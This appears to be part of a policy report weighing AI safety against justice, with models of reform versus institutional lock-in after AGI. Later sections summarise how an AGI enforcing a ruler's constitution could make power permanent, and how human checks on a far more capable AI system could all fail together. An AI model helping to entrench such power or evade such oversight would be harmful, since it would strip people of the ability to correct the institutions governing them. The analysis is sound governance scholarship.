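The most familiar claim about a shortage is that people who hear about extinction care less about biased software or lost jobs. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this on 10,800 people in three online experiments. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants read five headlines, with opening lines, about either AI's threat to humanity, its present harms or its benefits, except for a control group that read none. ChatGPT had rewritten all of them from real news stories in the style of the *New York Times*. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, and how much they would matter.

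The extinction stories did make people take extinction more seriously. On a five-point scale, ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm rose by 0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, or 6–7% of the scale's range. Ratings of its capability to cause present harms also rose, by 0.18 and 0.12, though the 0.12 rise could easily be due to chance after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. In every group of the third experiment, people thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

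One result does suggest a distraction effect. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, with a corrected p-value of 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. When Hoes and Gilardi tested this again in a larger third experiment, the rating was 0.11 points higher, a difference well within chance. A small distraction effect is therefore still possible, but it was not replicated.

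These experiments are good evidence about how people feel just after reading a few headlines. They are much weaker evidence about legislatures, because a participant can rate both risks highly, while legislators have to divide limited time between them. The experiments also didn't follow anyone through years of news coverage or observe a foundation dividing up its grants. Hoes put the finding modestly in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present problems.

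People can also pay less attention to a problem without worrying about it less. Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, used the arrival of COVID-19 as a natural experiment. As people paid more attention to the pandemic, they paid less to climate change, but their worry about it did not fall. If the same is true of AI, voters could stay just as worried about their jobs while the subject received less attention.

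There is little evidence on what politicians do. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) cites California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems in 2024 but vetoed one on catastrophic risk, the reverse of what the distraction argument predicts. This is only one governor in one year, and Newsom said he was worried about the burden on the state's AI companies, so the deepfake bills may not have hurt the safety bill's chances.

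In Washington, defence may have been the main competitor for lawmakers' time. ETO's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* covers 147 AI-related laws that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025. Most came out of the annual defence bills and applied to national security. A count of laws can't show what they displaced, but it gives little support to the idea that fear of extinction was using up Congress's time in those years.

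Campaign spending is a better reason for concern. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, estimates that AI-focused political groups spent $72.3 million on the midterms. Investors and executives who favour light regulation accounted for $27.9 million, and groups concerned with AI safety or hostile to the industry accounted for $44.4 million. Gage describes six factions, three of which spent heavily. The AI ethics faction, which concentrates on present harms such as discrimination, was not one of the three, so the new Congress could well spend less time on its causes. This does not show that safety campaigners took money from AI ethics, since a donor who fears extinction might otherwise have given to malaria research or kept the money. Evidence for that would be funders who cut ethics programmes to pay for safety ones.

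The two causes may even help each other. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested campaign messages and concluded that messages about nearby harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, raise concern about AI more than messages about extinction do. If so, even a campaigner who cares only about extinction would have a reason to talk about jobs.

### What the stories leave out

A story about risk can limit the responses people consider without changing their worries. Oldenburg and Papyshev found that all three texts they compared treat the future as fixed unless people adopt the writer's remedy. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute presents a choice between a global "off switch" and extinction, and Marc Andreessen presents one between free markets and stagnation. The Distributed AI Research Institute expects AI to entrench inequality unless marginalised communities gain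 power over it. A reader who accepts any one of these pictures has little reason to consider intermediate measures.

They see a similar narrowing in law. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used 10^26 computing operations as a trigger for its rules. This threshold, which the FRONTIER Act also uses, rests on the assumption that danger grows with computing power, and it leaves out labour and economic harm. Officials working from it will ask which models exceed the threshold but may never ask who loses their job, however much they worry about unemployment. Hoes and Gilardi's ratings would not capture this kind of distraction.

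But Oldenburg and Papyshev read only one text from each camp, and they acknowledge that they did not trace how such ideas reach policymakers. Legislators may have picked a computing threshold simply because computing power is easy to measure. Britain's AI Security Institute, which their survey covers, is a partial counterexample because it studies both loss of control and harms to society.

Definitions can exclude people as well as options. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) considers what would happen if "safety" meant only preventing future catastrophes. Research on present systems would count only if somebody could show that it helped prevent them, and politicians discussing safety would not consult experts on other harms. Someone who has investigated hospital software failures might know how to write an incident-reporting rule that covers both biased diagnoses and models that evade their controls.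 Without that person's advice, a committee may conclude that it has to choose which of the two problems to address.

### Agreeing on a policy for different reasons

In 2021 the AI policy researchers Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed a way for people who worry about present harms to work with people who worry about distant ones. They borrowed the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law, where it means that people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. It suits cases where the practical problem is urgent and the underlying dispute looks intractable. For example, two people could vote for the same limits on AI systems that manipulate opinion, one because the systems invade privacy now and the other because she fears a future ruler could use them to fix one set of values permanently.

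American groups did something like this in 2025, when Republicans in Congress tried to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* collected their objections. Encode AI, a youth-led group, wanted state legislators to be able to respond to fast-emerging risks, and the Teamsters union called the plan a disaster for working people. In a second list, the committee quoted a civil rights coalition that feared patients would have no redress if an AI system denied them life-saving care. The Teamsters could join the opposition without taking a position on extinction risk. Senators voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium, according to the Center for American Progress.

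That was an agreement to stop something, which is the easiest kind to reach. Anyone who wanted a state law on AI had a reason to join, whichever law they wanted. Agreeing on what to pass is harder, and people are tempted to settle for general principles. Stix and Maas thought this was the worst outcome, because a vague agreement hides the disagreement without producing a policy. They also warned that an agreement may break down as circumstances change, and that agreeing too early can cut short a discussion that would have led both sides to something better.

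Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* describes a March 2026 declaration whose supporters include the conservative figure Steve Bannon, the American Federation of Teachers and several faith organisations. They endorsed 34 principles under five themes, one of which is avoiding concentration of power. Bannon and the teachers may have quite different concentrations of power in mind. But the declaration also calls for criminal liability for executives whose products cause serious harm, a demand specific enough that a legislator could draft a bill from it.

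People with very different reasons can agree on precise priorities, but they still have to leave some things for later. In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) sent Senate leaders a letter whose signatories ranged from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund to Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies. They asked for binding safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and a federal minimum that left states free to add more, and described these as the least they would expect. They wrote that whistleblower protection and further rules on children's chatbots also deserved attention, but did not include them in these minimum demands.

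### One authority or many

A shared reason does not help where the aims conflict. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) uses the history of trade, environmental and other agreements to compare a single international body for AI with a patchwork of smaller ones. The evidence does not show a neat trade-off between speed and authority on one side and inclusion and adaptability on the other.

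A single body can have more authority than several separate ones. The World Trade Organization became so powerful that negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of clashing with it. Without a central authority, treaties can work against each other. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged manufacturers to switch to hydrofluorocarbons, which turned out to be potent greenhouse gases. Governments took almost three decades to agree on a correction.

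A single body, however, is slow to set up. In 1947, it took 19 countries eight months to agree on tariff cuts of 26%. The negotiations that began in 1986 involved 125 parties and took 91 months to reach cuts of 38%. AI is a hard subject for such talks because a few states have far more at stake and far more expertise than the rest.

Centralisation can help or hinder inclusion. A poor country can more easily afford to send experts to one organisation than to twenty. But strict rules put powerful states off joining, and negotiators may weaken the rules to bring them in. Having several bodies can make governance more adaptable because they can try different approaches, while a single body that fails may block anything better. Its founders can reduce that danger by fixing dates for renegotiation or letting its powers expire. Cihon and colleagues conclude that the design matters more than the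 number of bodies, and that locking in a bad central institution could be worse than fragmentation.

Only part of this is a true conflict of aims. Another part is a shortage of money to send delegates, which rich countries could pay for. Richer states have also excluded poorer ones. When developing countries wanted to discuss intellectual property at a United Nations trade body, richer states moved the subject to a different organisation and then to the World Trade Organization, despite the developing countries' protests. Even if governments solved both problems, a conflict would remain, because a body that could make a powerful state comply would need the power to override it, and that state would be right to ask what else the body might do.

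The trade-off is starker in deciding who builds AGI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers bringing private developers into one project led by the United States and its allies. This project could protect its secrets better and adopt higher safety standards, but it would reduce the number of leading projects from perhaps four to perhaps one. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* tentatively argues against centralising because of the danger from concentrated power, but calls the overall balance very unclear.

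Forethought's researchers are unsure even about the gain in security. A single project would have fewer systems to defend, but it might provoke larger and earlier attacks, and China might speed up in response. If centralising brought no extra safety, there would be no trade-off, because power would be concentrated without any benefit to security. A politician who asks people to accept concentrated power for the sake of safety should therefore give them evidence that it would make them safer.

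*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that spreading power out is not automatically safe either, because somebody still has to monitor dangerous capabilities once many people have them. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) treats central stability and dispersed checks as equally legitimate aims and proposes institutions for both. Its proposals include oversight bodies that can compel evidence, publicly owned AI infrastructure, competing developers, and expiry dates on any authority people give to AI systems.

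Such designs can make the conflict much less severe. For instance, a government could let an inspectorate halt any training run without letting it own a model. The power to halt every developer is dangerous, but much less dangerous than being the only one with AGI. A corrupt inspectorate could still halt every company except its favourite. Somebody has to decide how much of that risk is worth taking, and most of the people exposed to it will not take part in the decision.

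### Who may impose the sacrifice

The most demanding answer, that nobody should have to give anything up without their consent, does not work as a rule for a whole country because any one person could refuse, including the owner of a dangerous laboratory. Imagined consent is too easy to claim, since a senator can always tell herself that workers would agree to wait if they understood the risk.

Fair representation is a more workable test. The people who bear the burden must have delegates they can remove, and those delegates must have had a real chance to change the decision. In *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle*, Ahn (2026) objects to a hiring system that shuts disabled people out of its design, even if it recommends applicants from every group at the same rate. A safety law could similarly share its burdens evenly and still wrong the people who never had a say in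 it.

By this test, Congress has some right to ask American workers to wait, although company money weakens those workers' influence. It has a much weaker right to ask Kenyans, who can't vote in its elections. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* adds that neither warnings of extinction nor the usual lists of immediate harms capture what poorer countries have at stake. These countries' governments can sometimes set their own conditions, as they did in the 2025 pandemic agreement, which could not open for signature until states had settled how to share vaccines and other benefits.

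A minority can be represented and still lose the vote, which is one reason to want limits that no gain can offset. Ahn proposes a two-stage rule. Officials first exclude any use of AI that seriously violates basic rights, is plainly discriminatory or offers no independent way to correct errors, however well it performs otherwise. They then compare the remaining uses on criteria such as accuracy and cost. If they lack the information to judge whether a use respects a right, they may not assume that it does.

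Ahn's proposal is about AI systems such as hiring tools, and nobody has tested it, but the same reasoning can apply to laws. In the table below, each law has an invented score out of ten for safety and another for rights. The last two columns combine these scores, with safety given 70% of the weight in one and 80% in the other.

| Law | Safety | Rights | Total, 70% safety | Total, 80% safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
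| Emergency powers, including a ban on strikes | 10 | 1 | 7.3 | 8.2 |
| Strict licensing with few appeals | 8 | 4 | 6.8 | 7.2 |
| Audits with full appeals | 7 | 7 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

Emergency powers have the highest total under both weightings. If every law must score at least 4 for rights, they are ruled out, however much they improve safety. Legislators still have to decide how much weight to give safety, because of the two remaining options, audits win if it has 70% of the weight and licensing wins if it has 80%. Rawls's lexical priority is stricter, because it would keep putting liberty first even above the minimum.

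The case for such a limit is that the people who lose their rights are usually not the ones who gain, and that officials in an emergency have strong reasons to exaggerate the danger. But it is hard to decide where to set the limit. A minimum of 5 would have excluded licensing too. Ahn wants someone with legitimate authority to set the limit in advance, which again raises the question of who had a voice.

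A catastrophe is the hardest case for any absolute limit. If only the emergency powers could prevent a pandemic that would kill hundreds of millions, excluding them would protect the right to strike but sacrifice the right to life. A defender of absolute limits can answer that governments almost never know that nothing else would work. That is a strong argument against an indefinite ban on strikes, but a weak one against a narrow ban on publishing the design of a deadly virus, which also restricts a basic freedom. A limit that people could keep to in a crisis would have to be short and specific, such as a rule that nobody loses their vote or their access to a court.

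Pragmatists reply that refusing to rank aims also harms people. If Congress passes nothing because it will not put one group's claims behind another's, companies carry on as before, and the people a law would have helped lose out. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, describe a similar problem with waiting for better evidence. Calls for more proof helped delay rules on tobacco in the 1960s and on fossil fuels in the 1980s, which benefited both industries. Casper and his colleagues recommend starting with rules that help governments find and study AI's risks.

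This reply is right about inaction, but it also suits people who want a weak law quickly. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* quotes OpenAI's Chris Lehane asking for "a bias toward meaningful action over policy perfection". He does not say whose claims count as perfection, and his company would have to obey whatever Congress passed.

The need for somebody to choose also doesn't entitle whoever holds power to choose alone. If ranking is unavoidable, the people whose interests would be ranked last have the best claim to be heard beforehand. If a real emergency leaves no time to hear them, officials could act first, under a law that lapses after a few months unless representatives of the people ranked last agree to renew it.

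The groups that wrote to the Senate in September had more time than that. They left whistleblower protection out of their minimum. That choice is most likely to harm engineers who could lose their jobs for reporting a dangerous model, and those engineers are entitled to ask whether anyone consulted them.

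## How likely must later reform be, and would AGI leave time for it?

Those engineers might also ask how likely they are to get their protection later. It could be reasonable to wait if the chance is good enough, but if it is very poor, the groups would in effect have given up the protection. How good the chance must be depends on how much safety the first law adds and how bad it would be if unfair institutions then lasted forever.

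Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by William MacAskill and Guive Assadi, describes a hypothetical case where removing an extinction risk does more harm than good. Small terrorist groups have acquired biological weapons that could kill everyone on Earth. If countries form a strong world government, the risk of extinction from these weapons this century falls from 1% to 0%. But the world government also reduces cultural and moral diversity and makes authoritarian control permanent, which lowers the value of civilisation by 5% at all later times. If a future with neither extinction nor a world government is worth 1, the expected value of the future is 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 without the world government and 1 × 0.95 = 0.95 with it.

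Bostrom's maxipok rule favours the world government all the same. A 5% loss is too small to be an existential catastrophe, so a rule that considers only the chance of avoiding one ignores it. MacAskill and Assadi separate the two effects with a formula. Let P be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the value of the future if people avoid it, with the subscript b for doing nothing and x for the action under consideration:

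Change in expected value = (P_x − P_b) × K_b + P_x × (K_x − K_b)

The first term is the gain from making the future safer, and the second is the gain or loss from making it better or worse. For the world government, the terms are +0.01 and −0.05, a net loss of 0.04. This result depends on the figures. If the weapons carried a 10% risk of extinction, the future would be worth 0.90 without the world government and still 0.95 with it, so people would do better to accept it.

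### Are futures either near-best or near-worthless?

Maxipok would still be a good guide if cases like this never came up. It depends on an assumption that MacAskill and Assadi call Dichotomy. Under Dichotomy, possible futures fall into two clusters, one worth almost nothing and the other extremely good, and nothing people do can produce a future in between. If that were true, the only way to improve the long term would be to make the good cluster more likely.

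If Dichotomy were true, there would also be little to debate about postponing justice. A safe but unjust world would be either in the good cluster, where reform could add very little, or in the worthless one, where preventing it would already be part of preventing catastrophe. People can disagree about postponing justice mainly because a future could be well worth having and still be seriously and permanently unfair.

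One reason to believe in Dichotomy, and Bostrom has suggested something like this, is that any reasonably good civilisation might keep improving until it was close to the best possible. MacAskill and Assadi give the counterexample of an immortal dictator, who might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid hearing the arguments in case they were persuasive. A more economic version is that very rich people run out of things to buy for themselves and spend the rest on doing good. But some people want to be richer than everyone else, and they can't all get that however much wealth there is. Others would spend a galaxy's resources on temples to their own god.

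Another possible reason is that goodness has a ceiling. If a hundred billion people were living freely and happily on a restored Earth and beyond, few would give that up for a 0.1% chance of something even better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction, which suggests that such a world is near that ceiling. MacAskill and Assadi reply that badness doesn't seem to have a matching floor, since a hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad. Bad futures would then still differ enormously in how bad they are, and making a terrible one less terrible would matter a great deal.

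Dichotomy might also hold if the best use of resources were thousands of times better than almost any other, so that a civilisation that missed it would achieve almost nothing by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about this, but they point out that different groups may control different parts of the future. If the groups that use resources in the best way control 30% of them, the future is worth roughly 30% of the maximum, and a slightly different division of power would make it slightly better or worse.

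These arguments work well against strict Dichotomy, but maxipok can be defended with a weaker claim. Bostrom offered maxipok as a rule of thumb, which can still be worth following despite a few counterexamples if no other rule does better overall. MacAskill and Assadi criticise a more demanding version, on which any action that is near-best overall (achieving, say, 90% of the maximum possible impact) must also be close to near-best at reducing existential risk (say, 88%).

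The defender can also adopt a weaker assumption, that most permanent changes for the worse would destroy over nine-tenths of the future's value and so would themselves be existential catastrophes. Following Maxipok would then already mean preventing most of the lasting injustices that critics worry about. This assumption is harder to refute, but its implications depend heavily on where the line between a catastrophe and an "OK" outcome falls. In the earlier example, a few thousand shareholders own nearly everything and keep everyone else in comfort. That outcome would be a catastrophe if it were worth 8% of the best future and "OK" if it were worth 30%, but nobody can measure that difference.

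The most practical reply is that rival governments can agree on maxipok. The United States, China and Russia might all promise not to do things that could end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which institutions to make permanent. Some of MacAskill and Assadi's own proposals avoid this difficulty, though. Governments wouldn't need to settle whose values are right to agree that major treaties must lapse unless renewed, or that nobody may claim resources in space yet.

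### A break-even model

The model below illustrates how likely later reform must be for putting safety first to be the better choice. It is this report's own, uses hypothetical figures, and is related to MacAskill's model of surviving and flourishing.

Suppose a legislature can take one of two routes. On the safety-first route it passes a law aimed only at preventing catastrophe. On the joint route it pursues safety and justice together, which may take longer or produce weaker safety rules. A just future is worth 1, a catastrophe is worth 0, and

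- F is the chance of survival on the safety-first route;
- J is the chance of survival on the joint route;
- u is the value of a future in which people survive but institutions stay unjust;
- q is the chance that justice follows later on the safety-first route.

The safety-first route is worth F × [q + (1 − q) × u]. If the joint route always brings justice when people survive, it is worth J. The two are equal when

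q = (J/F − u) ÷ (1 − u).

With F = 0.95, J = 0.90 and u = 0.8, the break-even value of q is about 0.74. So although the safety-first route makes survival five percentage points more likely, it is better only if the chance of later reform is above about 74%. If defenders of the narrow law can't honestly say reform is that likely, the joint route is better on these figures.

But the assumption that the joint route always brings justice is generous. Broad packages get watered down, and courts and companies can obstruct them after they pass. If people who survive on the joint route end up with justice only 60% of the time, that route is worth 0.90 × (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 0.828, and the break-even value of q falls to about 0.36. Critics who point out that postponed reforms often fail therefore need to compare them with reforms attempted immediately, many of which also fail.

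If the joint route is much more dangerous, the safety-first route is better whatever the chance of later reform, q. If J is 0.70 and justice is certain for the survivors, the joint route is worth 0.70. The safety-first route is worth at least 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76 even if reform never comes.

MacAskill and Assadi's world government fits the same formula, with F = 1, J = 0.99 and u = 0.95. The break-even probability is 80%, so the world government would be worth forming if people had a better chance than that of regaining their freedom soon afterwards. In their example, however, the loss of freedom is permanent.

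The result also depends on how bad it is to live with injustice. With F and J at 0.95 and 0.90, and with justice certain for those who survive on the joint route, the break-even values are:

| Value of a safe but unjust future (u) | Later reform must be at least this likely (q) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 |
| 0.8 | 0.74 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 |
| 0.95 | Any chance will do |

A senator who would live comfortably under the unjust institutions might put u at 0.9 and accept an even chance of reform. A worker who expected to lose her income and her say in politics might put u at 0.5 and want near-certainty. Even if they agreed about every risk, they could disagree about the law. This is another reason to include the people who have to wait for reform in the decision.

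### What the model leaves out

Small errors in the survival figures change the break-even a lot. If J is 0.93 instead of 0.90, the break-even rises from 0.74 to 0.89, and if J is 0.85, it falls to 0.47. Nobody can estimate these chances to within a few percentage points. A reader commenting on Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a summary of MacAskill and Assadi's paper, raises the more basic objection that people don't know how to reduce existential risk. Some serious people would slow AI down, while others would press on in the hope of making it safe before somebody less careful builds it, and these policies can't both maximise F.

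Most importantly, the calculation omits the first step's effect on q, the chance of later reform. Suppose one safety law gives a 95% chance of survival and leaves unions, courts and state legislatures free to press for more, making later reform 80% likely. A stricter law gives a 96% chance of survival but takes powers away from them, making later reform only 30% likely. With u at 0.8, the first law is worth 0.95 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.912 and the second is worth 0.96 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.826. The joint route, at 0.90, falls between them. A clause that overrides state laws could therefore turn a good narrow law into a bad one, even if it made the country slightly safer.

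The model also treats survival as independent of justice once the legislature has chosen a route. If unfair institutions provoked sabotage or silenced people who noticed dangers, F would be lower than it looks. Because the model scores only the final result, a reform that arrived after forty years would count as much as one that arrived after two, even though people who died in the meantime would not benefit from it.

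Others would reject the calculation altogether, because multiplying u by a probability assumes that a large enough gain in safety can make up for an injustice. The model therefore suits decisions about dividing the profits from AGI better than decisions about the right to vote. A legislature might use it only to choose among laws that leave voting rights and access to the courts intact.

### The race between reform and lock-in

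So far q has no clock attached to it. In practice, reform has to arrive before institutions become too hard to change. Suppose that in any year there is a constant chance r of reform and a constant chance h of lock-in, for as long as neither has happened. These are rates, so the chance of reform over a very short time is r multiplied by that time, and likewise for h. When one of the two finally happens, the chance that it is reform is

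r ÷ (r + h).

If the yearly rate of reform, r, is 0.05, reform would take 20 years on average with nothing to stop it. If the yearly rate of lock-in, h, is 0.20, lock-in would take five years on average, and the probability that reform comes first is 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.20) = 0.20. If h is 0.02, lock-in would take 50 years on average, and the probability is 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.02), or about 0.71.

A probability of 0.20 is too low even for the easier break-even above, where the joint route brought justice only 60% of the time. A probability of 0.71 is well above that break-even but just below the stricter one of 0.74. To reach 0.74, reform would have to be 2.8 times as fast as lock-in.

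A constant rate of lock-in is unrealistic, because most of the worrying kinds require AGI. The chance of lock-in might be close to zero until AGI arrives and then rise sharply. The next table shows how likely reform is to come first if lock-in is impossible for some years and then occurs at a rate of 0.20 or 0.02, with r still at 0.05.

| Years before lock-in is possible | Reform first, if h is then 0.20 | Reform first, if h is then 0.02 |
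|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.83 |
| 20 | 0.71 | 0.89 |

Delaying AGI makes only a modest difference to the chance of reform if lock-in would be slow even after AGI. If lock-in would be fast, seventeen more years before AGI raise the chance from 31% to 71%. A single 90-day wait like the one Amodei proposes would raise it by about one percentage point, though waits before each new model would add up.

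Forecasts of AGI suggest which row of the table to use, but they disagree. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers whose median estimate for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence was 2047, about 20 years from now. Earlier surveys had given dates between the mid-2050s and the late 2060s, depending on the wording of the question. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) reports that in August 2025 the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of AGI at 77% by 2045 and 90% by 2100. Rost also notes that by 2026 leaders of major laboratories were projecting superintelligence within years.

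Company leaders have reason to sound optimistic because they need investors. But the survey is three years old and the Metaculus figures are more than a year old, which is a long time in this field. The researchers' predicted dates had also been getting earlier. A legislator planning a second stage in December 2026 would be unwise to count on twenty years, and she should at least check whether her plan would still work if she had only three.

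AGI could also change r. Good AI advice might help people design reforms and agree on them sooner. But if workers lost their bargaining power, r could fall just as h was rising.

### How AGI could make institutions permanent

The best-known account of lock-in is *AGI and Lock-in* by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They call a feature of the world locked in at a given time if people were notably uncertain about its long-run form before then and far fewer outcomes are realistically possible afterwards. A locked-in feature can still change, so a country's laws could change every year and still be locked in if they stayed within a narrow range.

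In MacAskill's summary of their main mechanism, one country, company or alliance dominates the world and wants its constitution to last. It trains an AGI to enforce that constitution, and builds every military and police robot to obey the AGI. It stores copies of the AGI in several places, so that no single attack can destroy it. Whenever somebody suspects that the system has drifted from its original goals, the rulers load an early copy and ask it. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to settle disputes about the American constitution.

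Past regimes ended partly because rulers died and their successors wanted different things. A ruler who could live indefinitely, or copy their own mind, would not have that problem. MacAskill imagines a Stalin who filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Rulers might also design the AI systems that made up most of the population, and perhaps even the preferences of human children, so that everyone sincerely supported the regime. No one would then demand reform, and r would be close to zero even without secret police.

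Some of these mechanisms do not need a single ruler. Two countries could bind themselves permanently by treaty if each could check that the other's military AI systems would obey it. Several groups could settle different star systems, which might be so hard to attack that whoever arrived first kept them for good. The groups that were powerful when settlement began would then stay powerful.

A regime could begin to make itself permanent before it had any of this technology. MacAskill gives the example of leaders who can secure their power for ten years, use that time to secure another twenty, and use those to secure forty. He calls this lock-in escape velocity. So h might not be zero before AGI. A company or government that gained a strong position in 2027 might still have it when AGI arrived.

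The first mechanism depends on alignment, since an AGI can't faithfully enforce a constitution that its makers have failed to teach it. But a very powerful AGI that pursued some other goal would be the catastrophe that safety-first advocates most want to prevent. Making AI obedient would remove that danger but also give rulers the tool they needed for lock-in. So the first stage of the safety-first plan, if it succeeded, could raise h.

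Permanence could also help the people waiting for reform. If two governments could make a treaty self-enforcing, they could write the second stage into it, with a date and a share of the gains for poorer countries. But they would have to want to, and to do it before they were so secure that they no longer needed anyone's agreement.

MacAskill and Assadi think that lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. MacAskill expects events this century to settle about a third of the variance in the future's value, mostly in ways that involve neither human extinction nor AI taking control. Even if that meant a one-in-three chance of complete lock-in by 2100, the average rate would be only about 0.5% a year, and reform with a 5% chance each year would come first about nine times out of ten. But most of the chance of lock-in would fall in the years just after AGI arrived, so the average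 understates the danger in those years.

### Whether people could still correct the institutions

Lock-in can happen without a ruler who wants it, if people gradually lose the ability to change institutions they still formally control. To examine this, Rost imagines an AI system far more capable than any human institution that governments have given a limited task, such as checking compliance with a treaty. The law limits its powers, people can suspend it, and governments must periodically renew its mandate. Rost even assumes that it tries to do its job.

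Rost tests this arrangement for legitimacy and accountability, and asks whether people can correct it, whether they can contest its power, whether it keeps to its task, and how well society would cope if it failed. The arrangement has structural faults in four of these six areas. Better design might fix two of them, the tendency of its task to grow and the danger of relying on a single system. The other two are harder to fix. People could not judge reasons they couldn't understand, and they would have no real power over a system that could always outthink them.

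Rost's most useful point is that the usual checks could all fail together. If a central bank explains itself badly, legislators can still question its governor and eventually appoint a different one, so each check works even if another is weak. When an AI system is far more capable than its overseers, every check depends on whether they can tell if it is doing well. Suppose each of three checks misses one fault in ten. Independent checks would all miss the same fault only one time in a thousand, but checks that rely on the same understanding could all miss it one time in ten.

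One could object that Rost guaranteed the result by applying tests from democratic theory to a machine defined as beyond human understanding. Rost answers that existing institutions get mixed results on the same tests, which shows that not everything fails them. This answers only part of the objection, because the conclusion still depends on the machine's reasoning being incomprehensible. Rost accepts that if researchers learned to translate that reasoning into terms people could follow, the problem of legitimacy might become an ordinary technical one.

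Rost does not consider how quickly governments would hand over such powers, or how they would divide the gains, so the analysis gives no estimate of h. It does suggest that r would fall after a handover. Workers who thought an AI system was dividing the gains unfairly would need to find out how it had done so, show that it was wrong and get somebody to overrule it. The powers to do these things should be written down before the system starts work, and even then legislatures may keep giving the system more tasks because its results are good.

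*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) does estimate, in years, how long this kind of decline would take. In Sahoo's account, AI systems that compete for attention push visible crises to the top of the agenda. Governments respond to each crisis by moving staff and money away from long-term work, and they let AI make more of the decisions because people are too slow. Officials lose the skill to question those decisions, the values that the systems started with remain in place, and people still vote but with little effect.

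The model behind this tracks people's capacity to question AI decisions. Each year that capacity shrinks by 8% multiplied by the share of decisions people have handed over to AI, and by a further 9% if they don't use it. If people hand over every decision and never use this capacity, it falls by 17% a year, to about 6% of its original level after 15 years. Sahoo finds that the loss becomes irreversible after 15 to 20 years in the main case, 8 to 12 with faster decline, and 40 to 50 with slower decline.

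The printed equation has no term that could make capacity grow, so different rates can only change how fast it falls. Sahoo takes it as a sign of robustness that every version reaches the same end, but that result follows from the missing term. If a government retrained its officials, or an angry public demanded human decisions, the equation would not include the effect.

The historical evidence is also weak. Sahoo reports that American federal spending on prevention, adjusted for inflation, fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, and from about 86% to 52% of all federal spending. The government spent well over $2 trillion in 2007, so $150 billion can't have been 86% of it. Even if spending on prevention did fall, that could show only that governments neglect prevention, since no AGI was making their decisions.

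Still, the timescales help show how much a delay would improve the chance of reform. If reform has a 5% yearly rate and lock-in arrives on a fixed date, reform has a 33% chance of coming first when that date is 8 years away and a 92% chance when it is 50 years away. Sahoo dismisses ordinary safeguards, such as procedures for challenging AI decisions, because they only move lock-in from 15–20 years away to 25–35. At the same 5% rate, that would raise the chance of reform from 53–63% to 71–83%, which could easily decide whether people were right to wait.

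### Would there be time for a long reflection?

Toby Ord's plan in *The Precipice* leaves the Long Reflection until humanity is safe. After the book appeared, a reader asked him whether people might have to lock some things in to become safe at all. For example, they might need worldwide surveillance to stop anyone from building a terrible weapon, which could lead to permanent tyranny or make people afraid to think freely. To make AI safe, they might have to give it values that they could not easily change, before they had worked out which values were best.

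Another reader suggested that a well-aligned AGI would make a long reflection unnecessary, because people could use it to think things through much faster. That might be true of difficult questions in ethics or economics, but it is less true of politics, where people need time to hear about a proposal, argue, organise and vote, and the losing side needs time to accept the result.

The question is serious for Ord's ordering because existential security is supposed to keep people's options open, and some ways of getting it would close them. The problem is smaller if measures that are easy to undo can make people safe. A law that suspends dangerous training runs for two years closes off far fewer options than a world police force does, though it may also protect people for less time.

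### Reasons to expect more time

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that AI will change society much more slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan expects its transformative effects to unfold "over decades". In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they describe what they call speed limits. After a laboratory produces a new ability, companies have to turn it into products, employers have to reorganise work around it, and everyone has to deal with regulation, all of which takes time however capable the model is. If they are right, democratic governments will have many more chances to correct early mistakes, and h will be low.

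AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both the speed limits and the slow spread that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, and objects to setting some risks aside as speculative. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* contrasts their view with AI 2027, a detailed scenario of very fast change.

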